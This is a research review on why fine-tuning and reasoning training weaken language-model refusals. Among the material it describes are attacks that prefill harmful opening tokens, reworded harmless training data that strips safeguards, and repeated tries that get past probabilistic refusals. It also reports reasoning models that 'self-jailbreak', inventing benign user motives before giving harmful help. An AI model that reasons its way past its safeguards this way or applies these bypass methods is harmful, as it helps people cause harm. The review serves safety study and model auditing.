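- Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".
- The raw Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, complied with 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as its first words, it complied with 2.1%.
- The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less after that.
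- When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained version went on to give a harmful answer in 42% of cases.

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals even if the data never mentions harm. Almost every example in an ordinary dataset begins by answering the question, so training makes the model more likely to open with a direct answer. Nothing in the data teaches it to make an exception for harmful requests, and some of this change carries over to them. Because the rest of an answer follows from its opening, a small change is enough to weaken refusals.

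The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, while leaving later tokens almost free to change. After training on chat summaries, Llama-2's compliance rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% with the original objective, and its summaries were nearly as good. Several methods for protecting refusals build on this idea.

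Safety training may have only a shallow effect on what a model writes, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signals separating harmful from harmless content grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on. Developers can also make the training itself deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. A model trained to reason at length writes many words before its answer begins, and that reasoning can lead it to answer instead of refusing.

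### Overlap with the weights behind refusals

A model's skills and refusals depend on the same weights, so training one can disturb the other. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights so that the model fits the examples better. If the gradient for a coding exercise points partly against the gradient for refusing, each step that improves the model's code also makes it less likely to refuse.

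Guo and colleagues tested whether training weakens refusals even without this conflict. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful training, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that resembled them least. Its compliance rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but most of the damage remains when it is avoided. A second way of ranking the examples helped less, and for one of three versions of the model it did worse than random choice.

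It is puzzling that training on harmless data weakens refusals, because refusals seem to depend on few of a model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deleting a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while deleting a random 3% did little. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a billion possible directions of change affected refusals. A random update would put only about a millionth of its squared length into those directions, so harmless training should leave refusals nearly intact.

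Springer and colleagues argue that training can start clear of the sensitive directions and still bend into them. Let g be the gradient of the new task at the start and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

Δ = −t·g + ½t²·Hg

The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can. Movement in those directions then grows with t², where t is training time. The harm to safety grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. This would explain why refusals sometimes hold for several steps and then fail quickly.

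The proof depends on strong assumptions. The original model must fit its safety data perfectly, training must proceed in infinitely small steps, and the result covers only the early part of training. Above all, Hg must point into the sensitive directions by at least some minimum amount. Springer and colleagues did not measure this for any real model because doing so requires too much computation. The loss of safety they call inevitable is inevitable only where that condition holds.

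However fine-tuning changes the weights, the model seems to keep its tendency to refuse even when it starts complying. Guo and colleagues measured which opening words a model favoured at each layer when it received a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the score for refusing words still rose in the later layers, but the score for complying words rose earlier and ended higher. Training on only ten safety examples, far fewer than a model would need to learn refusal from scratch, then brought the compliance rate back to 0%.

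Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one removed 96.9% of the difference between the two. This result doesn't show where the damage occurred, because after the final layer a model only has to convert its state into words. The swap would therefore restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

### What the training data has in common with safety data

Other explanations concern the fine-tuning data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a review of this research, lists similarity between that data and the developer's safety data as one cause of lost refusals. If a modifier's prompts resemble those the developer trained the model to refuse, but the new examples answer them, the fine-tuning contradicts the safety training.

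Similarity has a mixed record as a predictor. Springer and colleagues point to evidence that common measures of similarity predict the damage poorly. Fraser and colleagues summarise other research that attributes the damage to the format of the answers, with lists, bullet points and mathematics doing the most harm. But school mathematics was the least harmful of the three tasks for Llama-2 in the table above.

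Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written. Training on these answers reduced the model's safety far less than training on the original ones, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made it slightly safer. Changing the weights is therefore not enough to cause the damage, and the answers have to contain something new in content or style. This result is in some doubt because Fraser and colleagues describe their Llama model as instruction-tuned but link to the raw version, which would have had few refusals to lose.

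### The formal trade-off and its limits

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, express the idea of overlap mathematically. They consider a modifier who mixes safety examples into the training. The developer's own safety data is often secret, so the modifier uses a substitute and minimises

(loss on the new task) + λ × (loss on the substitute safety data)

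Loss measures how improbable the model finds the desired answers, and λ is the importance that the modifier gives to safety. Let S be the safety shortfall, meaning how far the loss on the original safety data lies above its lowest possible value. Let K be the same shortfall for the new task. Chen and colleagues prove that

S ≤ a/λ + (a term that grows with the mismatch between the substitute and the original safety data)

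K ≤ λ × (the disagreement between the two datasets' answers, summed over the prompts they share)

where a is a constant. A larger λ lowers the limit on the safety shortfall and raises the limit on the skill shortfall, which is the trade-off in the title.

The proof assumes that the model's log-probabilities stay within fixed bounds, that the model can give exactly the answers each dataset calls for, and that training finds the best possible solution. Real training only roughly meets the last two conditions.

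Both results are upper limits, so they do not prove that a gain in skill must reduce safety. If the two datasets share no prompts, the limit on K is zero for any λ, and the modifier can in theory gain the full skill and keep the safety. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a modifier who adds no safety data, because λ is then 0 and the limit on S is infinite.

A second pair of results covers a modifier who uses no safety data but keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original model. Then

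S(after) ≤ S(before) + L·ε

where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss changes near the original weights. The proof assumes that such a limit on the steepness exists. A small ε protects the safety training, but it also leaves the model less room to learn.

Chen and colleagues found these patterns in experiments with Llama-2-7B, using Orca, a general instruction dataset, as a stand-in for safety data. Code, which had little in common with Orca, was easier to add than general instructions. The researchers did not count refusals, so their experiments show how well a model retains an earlier dataset, which is weaker evidence about whether it still refuses harmful requests.

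### Harmless requests that the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the change in behaviour that each training example requires. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and the training data contains a helpful answer. To fit the example, the model has to answer where it would have refused. It may learn only to answer this kind of question, or it may learn to refuse less in general.

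To test this, they reworded harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original, harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of the examples. They then sent the model 520 harmful requests, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Model | After ordinary harmless data | After reworded harmless data | After openly harmful data |
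|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

What the model learned from the harmless data carried over to harmful requests only when it had initially refused many of the training prompts and those prompts shared no obvious surface pattern that it could learn to ignore. The 8B Llama model initially refused 94% of the prompts in a version of the data with such a pattern, and after training it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. In a version without the pattern, it initially refused 91% of the prompts and later failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. With no pattern but an initial refusal rate of only 33%, the figure was 11%.

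A more tightly controlled experiment used four sets of 100 examples with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training on the original wording. Each result comes from a single run, but the steady rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

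The rate of answers without a refusal also rose, from 11% to 94%, as the share of reworded examples in a set of 1,000 went from 10% to 100%. Most of the increase came above a share of 70%. The mean harmfulness score rose only from 1.33 to 2.47. Many answers evidently contained no refusal phrase but gave little harmful help, so the 94% figure overstates the danger.

Someone modifying a model for ordinary purposes could run into the same problem by accident. Medical and security datasets contain many harmless questions that sound alarming, and an over-cautious model may refuse some of them. This might help explain why health care training raised compliance more than legal training in Paramkusham's experiment, though nobody has tested that. Refusals of harmless questions cannot explain every loss of safeguards. Wang and colleagues also used 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked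 out as damaging. The 8B Llama model initially refused only 2% of them, yet its harmfulness score still rose to 1.59.

### Why the loss is partial

The balance between refusing and complying words also suggests why some refusals survive. Suppose that a model has only two ways to open its answer, and let the margin m be the score of the refusing opening minus the score of the complying one. The chance of refusing is then a logistic function of the margin:

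P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The following numbers are invented. Fine-tuning lowers the margin by exactly 1 for every request.

| Request | Margin, before → after | Chance of refusing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain refusal | 5 → 4 | 99% → 98% |
| Firm refusal | 2 → 1 | 88% → 73% |
| Weak refusal | 0.5 → −0.5 | 62% → 38% |

The same internal change barely affects the model's strongest refusals but makes it likely to comply with requests it only weakly refused before. A tester who only asks directly for bomb instructions might see no difference, while users with disguised or borderline requests would notice a large one.

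Real fine-tuning will not lower every margin equally, but the illustration fits the uneven losses of 2023, when refusals failed for malware and fraud before they failed for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the developers might have included less safety data on those subjects, which would have left the model with smaller margins there.

### Measurements inside the model

If refusals depend on something measurable inside a model, a buyer might hope to inspect a derivative without sending it thousands of harmful requests. One candidate is the refusal direction, which tracks whether the model will refuse. Researchers calculate it by averaging the model's internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. Fine-tuning might rotate this direction, so that the later layers no longer respond to it properly.

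Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of the derivatives in their audit with those of the base models. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 among those of Qwen3-1.7B.

This drift was only weakly associated with a derivative's average loss across the audit's four areas. The rank correlation was about −0.23 for the 12 small derivatives and −0.45 for the eight Llama ones. With eight models, a correlation must be at least about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Sushi-Coder got worse in all four areas even though its similarity was close to 1.

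Even the weak association may have little to do with drift. The Llama models with low similarity include the raw Llama and Aegis, which probably never had the base model's safety training, so their refusal directions would not be expected to match. Similarity also depends on arbitrary choices. Measuring at a different layer or averaging over more tokens can change it by about 0.5. Han and Takahashi measured at layer 28, and the Jailbreak derivative of Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.00 because its maker had changed only layers 48 to 63.

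Other internal measures have similar problems. Springer and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's weights in the directions that matter most for safety. Their score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when training updated all the weights, but it showed no clear relationship with harm under LoRA.

Wang and colleagues found that, in the part of the network they examined, the weight changes from training on their reworded data had a similarity of 0.62 to those from ordinary harmless data and only 0.14 to those from one set of openly harmful data. The changes therefore resembled those from ordinary harmless training, and the researchers saw the loss of refusals only when they sent the model harmful requests.

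## Why do reasoning-trained derivatives recognise a harmful request and still answer it?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so researchers can read how it discusses a harmful request. Derivatives trained to reason about mathematics or code often write that a request is illegal or dangerous, then help anyway. This is probably because the training makes a model far more inclined to comply while leaving most of its ability to identify harm intact. In many cases the model also invents an excuse for the user, which researchers call self-jailbreaking.

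### How an ordinary model learns to reason at length

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions is the cheapest method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They kept 1,000, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reproduce Gemini's text. Only about 54% of the solutions were correct, which they accepted because they wanted to teach the model how to reason. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they made it reason longer by adding "Wait" wherever it would have stopped.

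*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version, s1.1, learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. DeepSeek made its own distilled models in much the same way, but with about 800,000 examples. Other makers use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require reasoning from another model.

### Labelling a request as unsafe, then answering it

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three sizes of s1.1, two R1 distillations and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. They sent each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT collection without disguising them. GPT-5 scored the final answers, excluding the reasoning, from 1 (no help) to 5 (detailed, usable help).

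The base models complied with harmful requests less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning derivatives complied between 60% and 95% of the time. The worst fine-tuned model in Han and Takahashi's audit lost only about 14 points.

When Yong and Bach asked the derivatives whether each request in StrongREJECT was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95 to 99% of them. This is limited evidence that the models recognise harm, because every request in StrongREJECT is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. The question also prompts the model to consider harm, which a real user's request would not do.

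The models' reasoning is better evidence that they recognise harm, because nobody had asked them to consider harm in it. In one example, s1.1-7B received a request for help with a website promoting white supremacy. It wrote in its reasoning that promoting hate is illegal in many places and that the user might be "just curious" or writing a story, then produced a step-by-step guide.

### What counts as self-jailbreaking

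Yong and Bach define self-jailbreaking as a model reasoning its way past its own safeguards when the user hasn't tried to trick it. In a typical case, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, and the model supposes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request indicates this. Other excuses are that the question is hypothetical, that the answer has educational value, and that the law might allow an exception.

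Such reasoning preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest. They used GPT-5 to identify self-jailbreaking and compared its results with their own labels for 250 samples of reasoning. Of the samples GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the samples that contained it.

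In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. The definition of self-jailbreaking inflates this figure somewhat, because GPT-5 was told to look for cases where the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful".

The excuses do not seem to come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none of them.

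*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which the reasoning first identifies harm and later overrides that judgment. In a sample of 2,000 prompts from a collection that includes disguised requests, this pattern accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analysed. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the share was 93.7%. In only 37 to 41% of these cases did the reasoning invent a harmless motive or context. More often, in 57 to 59%, it treated a warning as sufficient and the model answered with a disclaimer.

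### Evidence from internal activations

To find out what the training had changed, Yong and Bach compared s1.1-7B with its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the base model opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to decline, and ran it on 100 safety-related questions. From the difference in activations they calculated a compliance direction, much as researchers calculate a refusal direction. Instructions to call every request safe or unsafe produced a direction for perceived harm. A model's score at a given layer is

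h·v / ‖V‖

where h is the model's activation at the end of a sentence, v is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined length of the directions at all layers.

s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score at the end of a harmful request, before it generated any reasoning, while its base model had a strongly negative one. The tendency of s1.1-7B to answer therefore preceded any justification in its reasoning.

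To test the effect of the excuses, the researchers stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until no excuse remained, leaving everything before it unchanged. The table shows the average changes in 102 cases.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With an excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without one | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

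Excuses about the user's intentions lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculation about the law lowered it the least, by 1.9. Perceived harm also affects the final answer. When Yong and Bach artificially raised it just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

This is good evidence that excuses contribute to harmful answers, but an excuse alone is not enough to produce one. Yong and Bach also trained a version of s1.1-7B with some safety examples, and about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning. The model's general tendency to comply may well matter more.

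The internal evidence also comes mainly from one small model, s1.1-7B, and part of it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to calculate the direction for perceived harm. Before the model began reasoning, it seemed to register harmful requests as safe when the researchers calculated the direction from its responses, but as strongly unsafe when they used the prompts. With either method, perceived harm fell where the model made excuses.

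### Where in the reasoning the refusal disappears

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different turning point, at the end of the reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In poorly safeguarded reasoning models, including R1 distillations, the estimated chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought compliance with harmful requests below 10%.

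*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that whether a distilled model refuses depends most on how its reasoning begins. Small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine the outcome, and the same patterns held for other models distilled from the same teacher. This extends the finding that ordinary refusals depend on the first few words of an answer.

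These results may be compatible. An opening sentence can make compliance likely, excuses can strengthen that tendency, and the final tokens can turn it into an answer. But Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and non-refusals from ordinary conversation, so a high refusal estimate midway through the reasoning may partly reflect the harmful topic rather than a tendency to refuse. If so, their results would be stronger evidence that the model continues to recognise harm than that it switches late from refusing to complying.

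*HarmThoughts* (2026) offers a way to compare the explanations. It sorts sentences from four models' reasoning into 16 categories, based on whether each sentence moves towards harmful help, away from it or neither.

### How much the study's design inflates the figures

Yong and Bach counted any answer that scored above 1 as harmful. A score of 2 includes answers that are "mostly unhelpful" but contain one useful detail, and answers that give only vague guidance. The range of 60 to 95% therefore measures how often the models failed to refuse completely, and overstates how often they gave serious help.

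Other tests of the same two R1 distillations produced lower rates. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful answers to 29% of the requests in one collection and to 33% and 45% in another. Both the requests and the judging differed, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

The study also limited reasoning to 500 tokens, far fewer than these models often use. Longer reasoning might have produced even more harmful answers. Yin and colleagues found that cutting reasoning short led to more refusals, and Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which models that skipped reasoning altogether were much safer. These findings make it less likely that the models answered harmful requests because the limit cut them off before they could reconsider.

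Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter distillation and in the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which reduces the concern that it depends on model size.

The choice of base models is a more serious problem. According to DeepSeek, five of its six distillations started from models without instruction tuning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a separate test described below, that model gave harmful answers to 62.6% of requests before any reasoning training, so its R1 distillation probably had few safeguards to lose. The same doubt applies to Nvidia's Nemotron model in the study, which descends from an R1 distillation. The s1.1 models are a much better test, because they started from instruction-tuned Qwen models that usually refused.

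### Imitated reasoning does more damage than reinforcement learning

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared derivatives trained on worked solutions with others trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using five sets of harmful requests and a different judge. The share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points on average after training on worked solutions, and fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

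| Derivative | Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked solutions | 9.9% → 50.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked solutions | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.3% → 17.1% |
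| CodeR1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 26.1% → 28.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Cho and colleagues' Math 7B model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.6% → 38.0% |

The result for s1.1-32B confirms that reasoning training can remove many refusals, even with a stricter measure than Yong and Bach's. The result for reinforcement learning is encouraging, but weaker than it looks from the average, because only the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on this test set, and that model already complied with most requests. The other four got slightly worse. The rise of almost six points in the 32B model is too large to attribute to chance.

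Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little harm from reinforcement learning. Let p(r) be the chance that the original model takes a particular route r to an answer, and g(r) the chance that this route passes the check. The ideal trained model then takes the route with a probability proportional to

p(r) × e^(g(r)/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. No answer to a harmful request can earn a reward for correct mathematics. All routes then have the same g, and their probabilities stay as they were. But this ideal model can change its behaviour on mathematics without changing anything else. A real model uses the same weights for both, so the formula cannot rule out damage to refusals.

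One of Yong and Bach's models, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone and still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. Their low threshold for counting a response as compliant may explain some of this. Reinforcement learning seems safer on average than imitating another model's reasoning, but a buyer can't assume that it preserved the model's refusals.

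*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned counterparts and found large safety losses in distilled models too. On adversarial requests, the distilled models scored 20% for safety, while their counterparts scored 80%. This gap also overstates what the training removed, because most R1 distillations did not start from those counterparts.

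In the same audit, distilled models refused 32.0% of harmless ethics questions and models trained on worked solutions refused 82.7%, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. The models trained on worked solutions also gave almost no correct answers to simple factual questions, so at least some of them were probably broken rather than cautious.

Long reasoning does not have to weaken refusals. Alibaba's own Qwen3 reasoning models complied with only 12 to 14% of StrongREJECT requests in Mao and colleagues' tests, although disguised requests succeeded far more often. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about written principles instead of mathematics or code, and its compliance with direct harmful requests stayed at 7.5%. The topics a model learns to reason about and the source of the reasoning it copies probably matter more than how long it reasons.

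### Recognising harm without refusing

Recognition and refusal are separate enough inside a model that researchers can change one without the other. Yong and Bach found that their directions for compliance and perceived harm were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1. They then asked reasoning models to classify harmful requests. When they weakened compliance, the models declined to do the task. When they weakened perceived harm, the models did the task but called the requests safe.

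Other evidence suggests that refusal is more fragile than recognition. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests much more than it damaged what their models had learned about science questions and recent news.

Li and colleagues restored refusals without any training. The most effective of three prompt changes reduced one R1 distillation's harmful answers from 29% to 1%, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%. Disabling neurons tied to reasoning also reduced harmful answers, while disabling a random 20% of neurons did not. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training masks safeguards without removing them. That is hard to establish for models that may never have had full safety training. In addition, one of the two test collections supplied the data for choosing which neurons to spare. Even so, the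 prompt results show that these models can still identify which requests to refuse.

A derivative can therefore identify harmful requests correctly in a test but fail to refuse them, so the only way to tell whether it still refuses is to check its answers.

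## Do the remaining refusals give a false sense of safety?

If a derivative refuses a few harmful test requests, a user cannot reliably conclude that it would refuse similar ones or that it gives little harmful help. Refusal rates differ so much between subjects that a good result in one is a poor guide to another. A model that refuses more often than before can also give more harmful help if its answers have become more accurate. Researchers have barely studied whether people actually draw these conclusions from refusals.

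### Refusal rates by subject

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how much refusals vary by subject. For each of seven subjects, Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios in two versions. One version asked the model to analyse a harm, and the other asked it to help someone cause that harm. Five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters answered each version three times, giving 4,200 answers.

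Google's Gemma 3, one of the five models tested, graded the answers. The table covers only the requests for help. An answer counted as compliance if its harmful guidance scored at least 3 out of 5. The last column uses a stricter threshold of 4.

| Subject | Compliance rate | 95% confidence interval | Compliance rate, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 10.0–20.0% | 1.7% |
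| Corruption | 21.7% | 15.0–28.7% | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 17.7–32.0% | 0.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 18.3–32.0% | 9.3% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 41.0–58.3% | 5.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 61.7–77.3% | 21.7% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79.7–91.3% | 56.7% |

Compliance varied just as widely within individual models. Llama 3.3, the strictest of the five, refused every request about environmental crime but complied with 52% of those about surveillance. Gemma 3 complied with 8% of the trafficking requests and 93% of the surveillance requests. If a tester had sent Gemma ten different trafficking requests, the chance of ten refusals would have been about 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, and those refusals would have given no warning about surveillance.

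Testing each subject separately would help, but the rates also varied within subjects. In the labour scenarios, the models never helped to exploit migrant workers, but they helped to monitor employees 84.4% of the time. Across the whole study, the subject explained 36% of the variation in harmful guidance, the scenario within a subject 26%, and the choice of model only 15%. A tester's choice of questions can therefore affect the result more than the choice of model.

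The four subjects with the lowest compliance rates are crimes with their own laws and enforcement agencies in the United States, while scientific fraud and surveillance mostly are not. Bugaud chose the subjects to differ in this way, so the 71-point range does not show how much refusals vary across harmful subjects in general. The requests also differed in wording, with more engineering language in the surveillance scenarios and more explicit mentions of crime in the others, and the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of legal status.

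Some of the compliance may not be a failure of the safeguards, because employers can lawfully monitor their staff in many places and developers may never have trained their models to refuse requests for help with it. But a user who saw the model refuse to help with trafficking, and so expected it to refuse these requests too, would still be wrong.

In 79% of pairings of a model and a surveillance scenario, the model identified the harm when asked to analyse the scenario but gave guidance when asked to help. Yong and Bach found the same inconsistency in reasoning derivatives.

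No human checked the grades, although a second AI judge agreed with Gemma on about 95% of 140 sampled answers. Bugaud ran compressed copies of the models without a standing instruction and tried only one wording of each request. Five closed models that Bugaud accessed through GitHub Copilot complied far less often. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest average compliance rates, at 16.4% and 9.4%, so compression alone doesn't explain the pattern.

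### From released models to derivatives

Bugaud tested models as their developers had released them, not derivatives made by others. The closest was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which must be one of DeepSeek's own distillations. The study therefore shows how uneven refusals can be before anyone modifies a model.

Fine-tuning probably makes the remaining refusals harder to predict. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), which analyzed 100 models, including medical and legal ones in actual use, found that a model often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. The base model's results did not predict the fine-tuned model's. The paper also warns that, without new tests, people can overlook failures inside and outside the field of the fine-tuning.

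The refusals a user notices can even be misleading. Someone who saw Sushi-Coder refuse innocent questions might reasonably think it was strict, although it had become more willing to answer harmful ones.

The form of a request can matter even more than its subject. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% when the researchers changed the form of the requests.

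### Fewer answers, more harmful help

Suppose that a test covered every relevant subject and form, and a derivative still refused 97% of the requests. That figure would not tell us how much harmful help the model gives, because some of its answers may be useless. The chance that a harmful request yields working help is

h = r × q

where r is the chance that the model answers and q is the chance that the answer is correct, given that it answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

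| Model | Chance of answering (r) | Chance that an answer is correct (q) | Harmful help (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Derivative | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

The derivative refuses 97% of harmful requests, up from 96% for its base model, yet it gives almost four times as much harmful help. It answers three quarters as many harmful requests, but its accuracy is five times as high (0.75 × 5 = 3.75). To be no more harmful than its base model, it would have to refuse at least 99.2% of harmful requests.

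This problem matters especially for derivatives because people usually make them to add a skill. How much q rises depends on how much the new skill helps with the harmful task. Finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, but learning to draft contracts probably doesn't make a model better at explaining how to make a poison. Fine-tuning can also lower q, because a derivative that loses general ability may get worse at harmful tasks outside its speciality.

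Training in CyberLLMInstruct weakened the safeguards and raised the exam scores, so both factors probably got worse. The exam scores don't measure q, though, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether the answers to harmful requests would work.

For the same reason, q must be measured on the harmful requests that the model answers, not on a separate test of its knowledge. A model might be able to answer half of a set of harmful requests correctly and comply with half of the set. It would give working help on none of the requests if it refused exactly the ones it could answer correctly, and on 50% if it complied with exactly those. Multiplying the two averages would give 25% in both cases.

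The formula also gives every harmful request the same weight. A correct answer about making a weapon counts as much as one about cheating on an expense claim, so two models with the same h can pose very different risks.

### When a lack of ability looks like safety

A tester who measures only how often a model gives working help with harmful requests can make the reverse mistake, because a model's incompetence can hide weak safeguards. For example, another hypothetical model that answers 60% of harmful requests but gets only 1% of those answers right would give working help on 0.6% of the requests, which looks safe. A derivative with exactly the same refusals but 50% accuracy would give working help on 30%.

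Something similar may be true of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports its refusals and its capabilities separately, using tests from the American and British governments' AI institutes. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A derivative that was better at hacking could therefore be more dangerous than K3 even if it refused just as often.

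Moonshot has since tried to lower the second factor. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro because of growing fears about AI-assisted attacks. A test that only counts refusals would miss both this change and a derivative whose maker had trained the ability back in.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models. Mistaking a model's inability to do harm for safety is therefore likely to matter more as models grow.

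Testers can also overstate the danger by counting every answer, even nonsense, as harmful help. They are then measuring r in the formula and assuming that q is 100%.

### What happens when a user tries again

A refusal rate usually describes one attempt, but a user can repeat a request. If every attempt has the same chance r of getting an answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is

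1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each try is independent, a model that refuses 80% of the time has an 89% chance of answering at least once in ten tries. Even the derivative that refused 97% of requests would have a 26% chance in ten tries and a 95% chance in 100.

If the software always picks the model's most probable next word, the same request produces the same answer every time, so repeated tries are not independent at all. Most chat software adds some randomness, but the tries are still not independent if the model always refuses some requests and only sometimes refuses others. An 80% refusal rate could mean that the model refuses each request four times out of five, or that it always refuses four fifths of the requests and always answers the rest. In the second case, the chance of getting an answer to a randomly chosen request stays at 20% however many times it is repeated.

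Most models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a model never answers half of the requests and answers the other half 40% of the time. Its average refusal rate is 80%, but ten tries at a randomly chosen request produce an answer only about 50% of the time. For ten attempts at the same request, 89% is the highest success rate consistent with that average.

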